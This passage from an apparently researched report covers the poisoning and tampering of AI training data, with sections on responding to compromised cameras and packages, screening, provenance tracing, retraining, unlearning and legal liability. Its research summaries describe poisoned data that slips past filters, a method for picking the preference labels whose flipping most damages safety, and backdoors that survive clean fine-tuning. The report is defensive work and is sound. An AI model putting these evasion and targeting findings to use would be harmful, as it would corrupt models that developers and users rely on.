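A supplier of household video therefore needs a longer procedure. Routine security checks detected neither of the cases above. A customer found Nikon's flaw by experimenting, and the altered LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a computer. The attackers apparently got into LiteLLM through a security check. A supplier can improve its chances of finding such problems by publishing an address for reports from outsiders. It can also occasionally ask people to film a known scene, such as a clock next to a test card, and compare the file with what the camera should have recorded.

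Once the supplier suspects a device or program, it has to stop the damage from spreading. Nikon could not stop offline cameras from signing files, but a supplier can refuse those files when they arrive. It should store them separately instead of deleting them, since some may be genuine and all may be evidence. LiteLLM paused all new releases, which kept its possibly compromised publishing system from sending out anything else.

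Investigators need copies of the device's memory, storage and access logs before anyone repairs it, because reinstalling the software would destroy much of this evidence. LiteLLM distributed a volunteer's scripts, which search the records of automated builds for the two altered versions. The scripts can help only companies that kept those records.

Next, the supplier has to revoke every key and password that the attacker could have read. It should issue replacements from a clean machine, because malicious code still running could steal them too. Everyone who checks signatures also has to learn of the revocation, and the Z6 III case shows that this does not happen automatically.

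In its security advisory, GitLab tells users to go back to version 1.82.6, the last known clean release before the attack. This removes the malicious package, but passwords already stolen remain exposed. FutureSearch reports that the code could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs together. A company that found the package on one machine in a cluster would have to examine the others, or rebuild them all from a source that predates the attack.

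Somebody then has to verify the replacement. LiteLLM published hashes of the versions it had audited so that users could confirm they had the same files. But an attacker who controls the publisher's accounts could replace both the file and its hash, so an outside check is worth more. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's team checked its last 20 versions with a security company, Veria Labs. OSV also includes an assessment by Amazon's scanner, which found no code for stealing secrets in a later release, 1.107.0. Such a scan can miss attacks it isn't designed to detect.

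The supplier also has to work out when the compromise began and ended, so that it knows which data is in doubt. Take a supplier that receives 160,000 hours of video a month, as much as Micro1 does. Suppose one of its servers installed the altered LiteLLM at 10:45 on 24 March. Staff removed it the next morning, but they changed the password to the video storage only at 10:45 on 30 March. An intruder with that password could have altered files throughout those six days:

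| Period the supplier examines | Video received in that period |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes, LiteLLM's estimate of the exposure | 150 hours |
| 3 hours, from Integrity360's timeline | 670 hours |
| 6 days, until the password changed | 32,000 hours |

The intruder could also have altered older files in the same storage, so a recording is not necessarily safe just because it is older. To verify those files, the supplier would need hashes made before 24 March and stored where the intruder could not reach them.

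When a camera that signs its pictures is compromised, the date the compromise began determines how many signatures remain useful. If a thief copied the signing key on 1 June, a picture with a May timestamp from a source outside the camera is still good evidence. The date recorded by the camera is not enough, because a thief who can sign pictures can also write any date into them. If the flaw was in the original firmware, the compromise began the day the signing feature became available, so none of the signatures can be relied on.

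### When a patch is enough

A patch is enough if the fault lies in software that the device can replace and the component that verifies updates is intact. The Z6 III appears to meet both conditions. Horshack never obtained the private key, so corrected firmware and new certificates should restore the value of the signatures. Zsystemuser's *Content Inauthentication*, a commentary on the case, suggests that the fix is probably as simple as having the camera refuse to sign a multiple exposure if the stored picture has no valid signature of its own. PetaPixel proposed not signing multiple exposures at all, which would inconvenience photographers little.

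A patch only fixes cameras on which it is installed. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) concluded that a final fix would probably require new firmware, and PetaPixel hoped that Nikon could block signing on cameras with the old version. A developer who buys video can also exclude unpatched cameras by accepting files only from devices that attest to the corrected version.

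The supplier has to replace the device, or at least the affected chip, if an attacker has altered the component that verifies updates, because the device could report that it had installed the new firmware while still running the old. The supplier also has to replace it if somebody has extracted a key that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip, because no update can make the key secret again. If the manufacturer gave every unit the same key, one extraction compromises them all.

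Physical faults also require new parts. Nikon's *Technical Service Advisory* (March 2026) announced that certain Z6 III, Z5 II and ZR cameras contained parts below its quality standards and might stop working. Nobody had tampered with the cameras. Nikon identified the affected units by serial number and offered to replace the parts for free. A supplier could find compromised cameras in the same way, and if it had recorded the camera's serial number with each video, it could also find everything those cameras had filmed.

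For a cheap head-mounted camera, replacement may cost less than an investigation, even when a patch would fix the problem. The supplier should still keep the old camera as evidence and check how the new one differs. Replacing a Z6 III with another Z6 III would not have helped in September 2025, because both would have run the same firmware.

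## Tests of screening, tracing and retraining after tampering

Replacing a camera or revoking a key doesn't fix recordings the developer already has. If the developer of the household assistant learns that someone could have altered a supplier's files over a six-day period, and no model has trained on those files yet, it can discard them all. With a supplier that receives 160,000 hours of video a month, the developer loses about a fifth of a month's footage but removes even altered files that look flawless. Screening makes more sense when the good data would be hard to replace, or when the developer doesn't know which batch is affected. If a model has already trained on the files, the developer also has to trace where they went and repair the model.

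### Screening before training

Deduplication keeps one copy of each document. Software finds exact copies by their matching hashes and near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two documents share. Deduplication can remove hundreds of planted pages made from one template, but it does little against Poison Fountain, which generates a different text for every request. An outlier detector turns each document into a list of numbers and flags documents whose numbers are far from the rest. A classifier filter learns from labelled examples of good and bad documents, then scores new documents and discards those on the wrong side of a threshold.

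A filter's usefulness depends on the share of bad documents it catches, c, and the share of good documents it wrongly flags, f:

bad documents left = bad documents × (1 − c)

good documents lost = good documents × f

If a dataset contains 250 bad documents and 100 million good ones, a filter that catches 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones would leave about 12 bad documents and discard a million good ones. Only about one in 4,200 discarded documents would be bad, and a person checking them at one a minute would need almost 17,000 hours.

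Twelve documents may be too few to do harm, since 250 were enough in the pretraining experiment with the gibberish backdoor but 100 were not. However, an attacker who expects the filter can plant 5,000 documents so that 250 get through. A second filter that independently catches 95 per cent would raise the number needed to 100,000, but filters that examine the same features tend to miss the same documents.

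Screening a whole crawl can take fairly little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes text about biological threats from pretraining data. A word list clears 91.58 per cent of documents, and a slower classifier checks only the rest. The same design could look for false claims about descaler, but only if the developer already suspects that topic, and it would miss a planted document that avoids the listed words.

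Results against deliberate poisoning depend heavily on the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines pictures and text, was tested on 19 poisoned datasets. On average, it caught 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. The best of three older filters caught 46.9 per cent of the poisoned examples. At TraceGuard's average rates, four bad documents would remain in the earlier example and 5.4 million good ones would be lost.

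Filters for ordinary web text do much worse, because they were designed to judge quality. In their study of Poison Fountain, Zhang and colleagues also ran three published sets of poisoned data through such filters, along with clean versions of the same data. The shares that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version passed more often. A filter that removes clean and poisoned documents at the same rate doesn't reduce the poisoned share. A quality classifier used for one public training set passed 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text but 11.2 per cent of real English web pages.

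*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors and an AI judge on crowdsourced fine-tuning examples, including some that an attacker had written to make the model leak private data. Most configurations detected none of the attacker's examples, which resembled ordinary, on-topic questions and answers.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes the most difficult case for screening. The attacker controls a model that writes fine-tuning examples and gives it a liking for, say, the United Kingdom. Models trained on its examples picked up the liking even after the researchers had removed every example that seemed to refer to the country. None of the 11 defences reliably stopped this, not even an AI judge with a full description of the attack or a model that paraphrased every example. The filters did stop standard attacks. A classifier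 trained to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

In most of these tests, every example came from the compromised model, and the effect weakened when the researchers mixed in clean examples. A developer who had recorded which model wrote each example could discard all the examples from the compromised model without having to recognise the bad ones.

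### Tracing data and behaviour

A useful provenance record for a preference label contains the account, the supplier, the time, a hash of the prompt and both answers, every later change, and every training run that used the label. The main official guidance on such records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends an append-only ledger, in which each correction is a new entry digitally signed by whoever made it, and the old entry stays. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails.

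Someone who rents a rater's account can still submit false labels with valid signatures. Once the developer learns when the account changed hands, they can use the record to find every label made after that date.

When nobody knows which channel is compromised, the developer can work backwards from a suspicious behaviour. An influence estimate predicts how the behaviour would change if one item had been missing from the training data:

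change ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(item)

Here ∇L(item) is how the item's loss changes with the model's weights, ∇f is how the behaviour changes with them, and H measures how firmly the full training set constrains them. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, a 70 to 30 split among honest raters put answer A's score 0.847 above B's. The estimate is that removing one vote for B would widen the gap by 0.0333. Recalculating the scores without that vote gives an increase of 0.0339.

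Estimates for single items are less reliable when many items have a combined effect. In that example, 40 false votes produced a tie. Their estimated effects add up to 0.57, but removing all of them would widen the gap by 0.85. The estimate is also the same for a false vote for B as for an honest one, so it can be used to find influential labels but not to tell which ones are dishonest.

For a large neural network, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence estimates to find poisoned training images before unlearning them. Its tests cover three attacks on image models, two of which change the labels. The third, Witches' Brew, leaves them correct. These tests don't show whether the method could find a few hundred poisoned documents in a language model's pretraining data.

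Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside the reward model instead. Their method works as follows:

1. They train a reward model on about 102,000 comparisons that concern safety.
2. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the reward model's internal activity as a combination of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time.
3. They look for features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, have GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety, and keep 32.
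4. They score every comparison by these features. A high score means that the chosen response looks much safer than the rejected one.

The scores were very effective for choosing which labels to corrupt. Flipping the 0.5 per cent of labels with the highest scores, about 510, lowered the smaller model's result on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 83.1. Flipping the top 5 per cent lowered it to 71.8, while flipping a random 5 per cent resulted in 92.8. The targeted flips hardly affected the model's result on ordinary chat, so a general quality test could miss them.

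The evidence for SAFER as a defence is weaker. Removing the 4 per cent of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the safety result from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. But this data contained only ordinary mistakes, and nobody had attacked it. In principle, the method should also find this attack, since swapping the two responses turns a high score into a low one. Shi and colleagues did not test this, and false labels might distort the reward model that the features come from. A developer worried about Brand K would also need features for brands.

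### Going back to a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. The most dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the first bad record, remove the tampered batch from the data, and train again from there.

How much retraining a clean checkpoint saves depends on when the bad records entered training. If 250 altered documents lie at random positions in a pretraining run, the first one appears, on average, only 0.4 per cent of the way through. Almost every checkpoint is then affected, and the developer has to start nearly from the beginning. If the bad records are preference labels, the checkpoint from the end of fine-tuning is still clean, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive earlier stages.

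Retraining also fails if the developer removes only some of the bad records. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the new model learns the same trigger from the poisoned records that remain. This is a reason to remove the whole batch instead of only the records that a filter flagged.

### Further training on clean data

A developer who built on another company's model may not have that model's training data or early checkpoints. They can still train the model further on clean examples, which may remove the backdoor.

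*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining on three coding agents with a backdoor that initially worked every time. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked in 7 to 20 per cent of tests, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely changed those rates. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to last, the final rate in one model rose from 20 to 76 per cent. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a much shorter course of clean training left the backdoors intact.

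Even a rate near zero does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training suppressed a backdoor almost completely, but a small amount of altered preference data could bring it back.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, at a fraction of the cost of retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight methods favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10 per cent of the computing power of the original training. In one test, the researchers altered 1,250 of 50,000 training pictures to make an image classifier generally worse:

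| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the altered pictures | 89.2% |
| More training on the remaining pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, in which a copy of the model learns selectively from the original | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| New training of the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversal of the training steps on the altered pictures | 10%, the same as guessing |

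More training on the remaining pictures worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks that make a model misclassify chosen pictures. The attacks also included a trigger word in film reviews for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and no method matched retraining across all of them. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied with the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 false labels, but not 5,000.

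Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common check, which tests whether the model still does unusually well on the deleted items, gives false reassurance. Most unlearning methods passed it, but when the researchers added a known pattern of faint noise to some training items, the model still responded to that pattern after unlearning.

The effects of poisoned data may be hard to remove for two reasons. Poisoned items move a model's weights further than ordinary items do, so a small computing budget isn't enough to move them back. They also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. The evidence offered for both reasons comes from simple linear models, but the second would help explain why backdoors survive clean training. It also implies that a repair should use the poisoned items themselves.

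Two studies from 2026 did use a trigger in the repair. Bouger and colleagues tested six language models and eight kinds of backdoor. They planted most of the backdoors themselves, but two of the models already had language-switching backdoors from their original pretraining. For each trigger, they trained a separate copy of the model to continue normally after it. This often weakened other backdoors too. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence resisted repair unless the researchers targeted them directly. This matters for coding agents because an attacker may want an agent to produce one fixed command.

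A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by planting a second one and then removing that. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. After the researchers also trained the model to ignore the second trigger, the original attack worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the old trigger remained in the model's internal activity, so the backdoor might be easier to restore than to plant afresh, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

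### The NSA guidance compared with the evidence

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the guidance. Some of its recommendations have experimental support, while others rest on reasoning that later experiments have complicated:

| Recommendation | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
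| Check file hashes at download | Good | Stops later replacement of a file, at the cost of many harmless changes; cannot detect a file that was bad from the start |
| Keep a signed, append-only record, including for RLHF data | Indirect | Makes removal of a batch possible; cannot detect false labels from a genuine account |
| Delay or randomise web snapshots | Estimated only | Edit histories suggest a large benefit for Wikipedia |
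| Detect anomalies and filter data | Mixed | Very good against some attacks, useless against others |
| Trust an item only if many websites carry it | Doubtful | The Pravda network has more than 190 websites |
| Add more clean data | Depends on the attack | Weakens Phantom Transfer; made little difference to backdoors with rare triggers |
| Treat abrupt changes in performance as a sign of attack | Weak | A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears |

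The NSA calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods. It recommends deduplication mainly because repeated items make models less accurate. It advises adding clean data only when there are few poisoned examples. But a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, so this advice is not necessarily safe even in those cases.

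### A recovery plan for one rater account

Suppose a rater rents out her account from 3 to 31 March, and the person who rents it submits 1,000 labels. These labels go into a set of 100,000 comparisons with one label each. The developer releases the household assistant in May, and the labelling company discovers the rental in June. Assume that a label costs $1, rerunning preference training costs $40,000, and retraining the whole model costs $5 million.

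| Step | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Suspend the account, save its logs and keep its labels out of new training runs | A few hours |
| Search for linked accounts | Compare payment details, devices and answers; include any linked account in the later steps | About a day of staff time |
| Set the period | Treat all labels from 3 March as suspect; include earlier ones if login records don't show a clear change of user | The rater's earlier, probably honest labels |
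| Trace | List every dataset, reward model and release that used the labels, and any training data those models wrote | Minutes with good records |
| Protect users | Test the released model on the subjects of the labels; restore the previous version if the answers are dangerous | Several days of staff time; possibly the improvements made in May |
| Replace the labels | Remove all 1,000 and have three other raters judge each comparison | $3,000 |
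| Repair | Return to the checkpoint before preference training and rerun that stage, including the reward model | $40,000 |
| Verify | Compare the old and new models on the same subjects; hold back user ratings of the old model's answers | Several days of staff time |

The developer removes all 1,000 labels because proving which ones are false would cost more than replacing them. The new judgments also help reveal a motive. If the account agreed with the other raters on most subjects but disagreed on nearly every comparison about descaler, the developer knows to test the model on that subject.

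Unlearning with a tenth of the computing power would save $36,000, but to check whether it had worked, the developer would want a retrained model for comparison, which costs $40,000. If the bad data entered during pretraining, $5 million would be at stake, and the developer might reasonably try unlearning, restrict what the model can do, and leave the bad data out of the next model.

If the tests find nothing wrong, the developer could also wait and remove the labels at the next scheduled training run, which would cost almost nothing extra. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who flipped randomly chosen labels needed about 1,700 to plant a backdoor, so 1,000 might not be enough. Waiting is harder to justify if the search found linked accounts or if the assistant can run commands, because tests that don't include a backdoor's trigger would miss it.

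All of this depends on the developer having recorded which account made each label. Without that record, the developer would have to discard everything the labelling company supplied in March. If the dates were also unknown, the developer would have to pay $100,000 to have the whole set labelled again.

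## Legal texts and cases on who must prevent tampering and who pays

In the recovery plan for the rented rater account, the developer spends at least $43,000 on new labels and another round of preference training. Its chance of getting that money back depends on what the tamperer did and whether anyone can find them. A user injured by a corrupted model, however, may have a claim against companies that did not tamper with anything.

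### Damage to data under US and EU criminal law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data, so an altered label can count as damage even if every computer still works normally. The offence closest to data poisoning is knowingly sending information, code or a command to a protected computer and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Protected computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost every computer on the internet.

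A person can commit this offence without breaking into a computer, because the damage, not the access, has to be unauthorised. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) contrasts it with the statute's access offences on this point. The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in federal trials in the western United States, follows the statute's wording. Jurors must find that the defendant knowingly sent something to a computer and, as a result, intentionally impaired data or a system without authorisation.

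Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it causes a listed harm, such as physical injury or losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and usually up to one year otherwise. The maximum rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury. A victim can also sue for compensation if the case involves one of five listed harms, but must do so within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Loss includes the reasonable cost of assessing the damage and restoring the data or system, so the developer's $43,000 would probably qualify.

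*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) obliges EU member states, except Denmark, to make certain attacks on computer systems criminal offences. Article 5, *Illegal data interference*, covers intentionally deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data without right. "Without right" means that the system's owner has not authorised the conduct or that national law does not permit it. Article 4, on system interference, also covers inputting data, but only if this seriously hinders or interrupts the system. States may leave minor cases unpunished.

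The different wording of these two articles matters for data poisoning. Article 5 covers flipping an existing label, because that alters data. Neither article clearly covers adding a false new label, because this only inputs data and a model trained on the label keeps running. A prosecutor could argue that false records make the dataset as a whole deteriorate, but a court would have to accept that reading.

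### Four tamperers

The table shows how well each claim fits the wording of these texts and the general rules of contract and fraud law. "Open" means that the wording leaves the point for a court to decide.

| Tamperer | CFAA damage offence | Directive 2013/40 | Contract | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who edits a supplier's labels | Clear | Clear | No contract | Rarely needed |
| Rater who takes a bribe | Open | Open | Strong for the supplier | Strong |
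| User who submits insincere ratings | Open | Weak | Depends on the terms of use | Weak for one account, stronger for many false ones |
| Site owner who serves false text to crawlers | Open | Weak | Usually no contract | Weak |

An intruder who steals a supplier's password and edits its labels commits the US damage offence and the EU offence of data interference. The EU offence of illegal access also applies, but only if the intruder got past a security measure. If a supplier left its storage open to everyone, reading the files might not be an offence under the EU directive, though changing them would be. An intruder who copies the labels without changing them does not commit the US damage offence, because the labels' integrity is intact, but does commit a separate offence of obtaining information without authorisation. In all these situations, the developer's main difficulty is finding the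 intruder and getting money from them.

The bribed rater is a harder case because the supplier gave her an account to submit labels. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to look up that information, even though his purpose was improper. The same reasoning would probably protect the rater from the access offences. For the damage offence, a court would still have to decide whether a false new label impairs the dataset's integrity, and whether permission to submit labels includes permission to submit dishonest ones.

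Suing the labeler is simpler than prosecuting her. When she submits a label for pay, she implies that it records her own judgment, so the supplier could sue her for fraud, and for breach of contract if her terms require honest work. The developer usually has no contract with her, so it would sue the supplier for delivering bad labels. It could also sue her for fraud if she knew that the supplier would pass her labels on. The maker of Brand K is a more attractive defendant because it has more money and paid her to break her contract.

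The CFAA also prohibits trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. This could cover the trade in rater accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated, since the buyer and seller both deceive the platform about who will do the work. The prohibition applies even if the buyer labels the data carefully.

A customer who gives a false answer a thumbs-up has usually promised the developer less than a paid rater has. The terms of use may forbid manipulation, but the preamble to the European Union's directive rules out criminal liability when the only wrong is accessing a system in breach of such terms. Fraud is also doubtful, because a developer who invites everybody to rate answers can hardly claim to have relied on one person's sincerity. Opening 20 accounts under false names is a clearer misrepresentation, but the developer would still have to prove that the ratings from those accounts, and not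 thousands of others, changed the model.

The EU directive does not apply well to website owners who join Poison Fountain, because the developer's own program collects the false text and puts it into the training set. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would have to argue that answering a crawler's request amounts to knowingly sending information to the developer's computer. Intent would be easier to prove than usual, since the project's stated aim is to do damage. The site owner could reply that the developer chose to take the text, especially if the owner had asked crawlers to stay away. A fraud claim has a similar weakness, because the developer must have been justified in relying on the text.

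An artist who uses Nightshade is in much the same position as this site owner, and might bring her own copyright claim against a developer who copied her pictures. An attacker who plants comments on other people's pages has less right to post there. But most sites with comment sections invite anyone to write in them, so the question is again whether a general permission covers dishonest use.

### Insiders at two Chinese companies

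The best-known lawsuit over tampering in AI training concerns code, not a collection channel. In November 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with the code of a model training project that June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It acknowledged that he had affected only a research project and not its official ones. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that a claim of this size against an intern is unusual in China.

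The court ruled for ByteDance, finding that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6 per cent of the damages claimed, and deprived him of all his wages. Bloomberg reported the outcome in October 2026, and *挑战李飞飞*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relayed it. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong. His account describes a dispute over computing power, which is much less serious than the sabotage of a model described in rumours on Chinese social media. ByteDance itself called those rumours misleading.

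A Beijing court treated another insider more severely. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an algorithm engineer who deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data to free server space for his own use. The court sent him to prison and ordered him to pay damages. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details should be checked against the judgment. If they are correct, this is one of the few cases in which a court has punished someone for destroying training data. Neither man seems to have wanted to change what a model would do. Both interfered with their employer's work to gain use of its computers, which was much easier to prove than planting a backdoor would be.

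### Duties to prevent tampering

An insider can be punished because the employer knows who he is. For attacks from outside, legislators have increasingly placed responsibility on the companies that could have prevented them. The preamble to the 2013 directive already encouraged member states to create liability for organisations that clearly fail to protect their systems.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning and requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable technical protection against attempts to manipulate the training data or any pre-trained components. This protection must include prevention, detection and response "where appropriate". The article does not prescribe methods, so a provider can choose between hashes, filters and audits, but must be able to justify the choice. Article 10 also requires the provider to manage how it collects and labels data and to know where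 the data came from.

High-risk systems include those that help select job applicants or act as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A household assistant that answers questions about kettles is not in either group. The duty was due to apply to sensitive uses such as recruitment from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027. The duty will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

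The model underneath the household assistant may come under another part of the Act. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55, which has imposed this duty since August 2025, mentions neither training data nor raters. The duty would probably cover a break-in that let someone rewrite preference labels, since the labels determine the model's weights. A bribed rater at an outside supplier is a more doubtful case, because nobody has breached the developer's security.

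The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the relevant law for recording devices. From 11 December 2027, its main duties apply to makers of hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. They must protect data and programs against unauthorised changes and fix vulnerabilities with security updates throughout a support period. The support period is normally at least five years, or the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

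Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. Once a manufacturer learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines would not have applied to Adam Horshack's discovery about the Nikon Z6 III, even if the law had been in force, because the duty concerns flaws that a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission, and Horshack tested cameras that he owned. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users. Without that notice, a video supplier might keep accepting files from a compromised camera for months.

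China is unusual in having a national standard on the security of data labelling for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It covers labelling platforms, the rules labellers follow, the labellers themselves and the checking of their work. The T marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Binding 2023 rules on AI services already require providers to write clear labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of the labels. A provider could use the standard to show it had done this properly, and a customer could make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

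### The EU Product Liability Directive

A company that neglects its duties under the AI Act may be fined, but the money goes to the authorities, not to people injured by the system. Their main route to compensation in the EU will be *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date brought forward by one day in a May 2026 correction. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new rules into national law. A claimant will rely on her own country's version, so she needs to check whether her country has met the deadline and whether it has used the few options the directive leaves open.

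The directive defines software as a product, and its preamble includes software used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer of a defective product must compensate an injured person even if it was not careless. However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that the owner does not use professionally. A household that spends €50 on unnecessary Brand K tablets because of a bribed rater has only lost money, so it has no claim under the directive.

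A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The lack of a legally required protection is therefore evidence that a product is defective, but a successful attack does not automatically make it so.

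Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A software developer cannot do this while it controls the software, which it does if it can supply updates. If the household assistant is safe when a customer buys it but false user ratings corrupt an update six months later, the developer is responsible for the updated version. The same rule covers a camera maker that fails to supply an update needed for safety.

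The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Few users could do this for a neural network without help, so the directive gives them several advantages:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
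- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

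The developer may rebut each of these presumptions. A court could order it to disclose its provenance records. The directive's penalty for non-disclosure refers to evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it may not apply to a developer that kept no records. But without records, the developer would find it hard to rebut a presumption or to prove later which supplier delivered the bad data.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same if a defect and a third party's act, such as tampering, together caused the damage. The developer therefore cannot reduce what it owes an injured user by blaming the attacker. It can do so only if the user, or someone for whom she is responsible, was at fault.

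The developer's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developer's own ignorance is not enough. It could cite the failure of screening against Phantom Transfer. The claimant would answer that the defence concerns the fault in the finished product, which ordinary testing may reveal even if no filter can find the altered data. The defence is therefore much stronger for a backdoor with a rare trigger than for a fault that appears in everyday use. Member states may abolish the defence for certain products.

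### A burn traced back to a camera

Suppose a supplier records people using kettles with head-mounted cameras that also measure surface temperature. An attacker exploits a flaw in the cameras' firmware to make hot kettles register as cool. The developer trains the household assistant on these recordings and releases it in January 2027. A customer points her phone at a kettle and asks whether she can touch it. The assistant tells her it is cool, and she burns her hand. Treatment and lost pay cost her 30,000 euros or dollars.

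| Defendant | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Liable under national law | Liable for an intentional or reckless wrong, and perhaps under the CFAA |
| Developer | Liable without fault if the assistant is defective | Liable if careless, or if the court applies product liability to the assistant |
| Camera maker | Liable without fault if insecure firmware made the camera defective and this caused the burn | Similar claims to those against the developer, with a longer chain of causes |
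| Data supplier | Liable without fault only if the recordings count as a component; otherwise under national negligence law | Liable if careless and if it owed a duty to the customer |

The customer's strongest legal claim is against the attacker, but it is probably worth the least because she would first have to identify them. In the EU, she would therefore sue the developer. She would only have to show that the assistant mistook a hot kettle for a cool one, which she can do without knowing about the cameras, the supplier or the attack. The court could treat the mistake as an obvious malfunction, and a burn is the typical result of such a mistake. If the developer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative instead.

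The developer might argue that the assistant only gave the customer wrong information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect health advice did not make a printed Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the new directive also states that information is not a product. The customer could reply that the fault lies in software that is supposed to recognise what is in front of its camera. This seems the better argument, though it would be less convincing if the assistant had merely repeated a planted falsehood about descaler. Where a court draws the line between defective software and false information matters a great deal for language models, because their output is mostly text.

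The camera maker sold a separate product that the customer never touched, but the directive does not require her to have bought or used it. Article 13 also prevents the maker from using the attack to reduce its liability. She would struggle to prove that the firmware flaw caused her burn, because the recordings passed through a supplier and a training run first. She would need to show that the altered recordings changed the model, which researchers find hard even in their own experiments.

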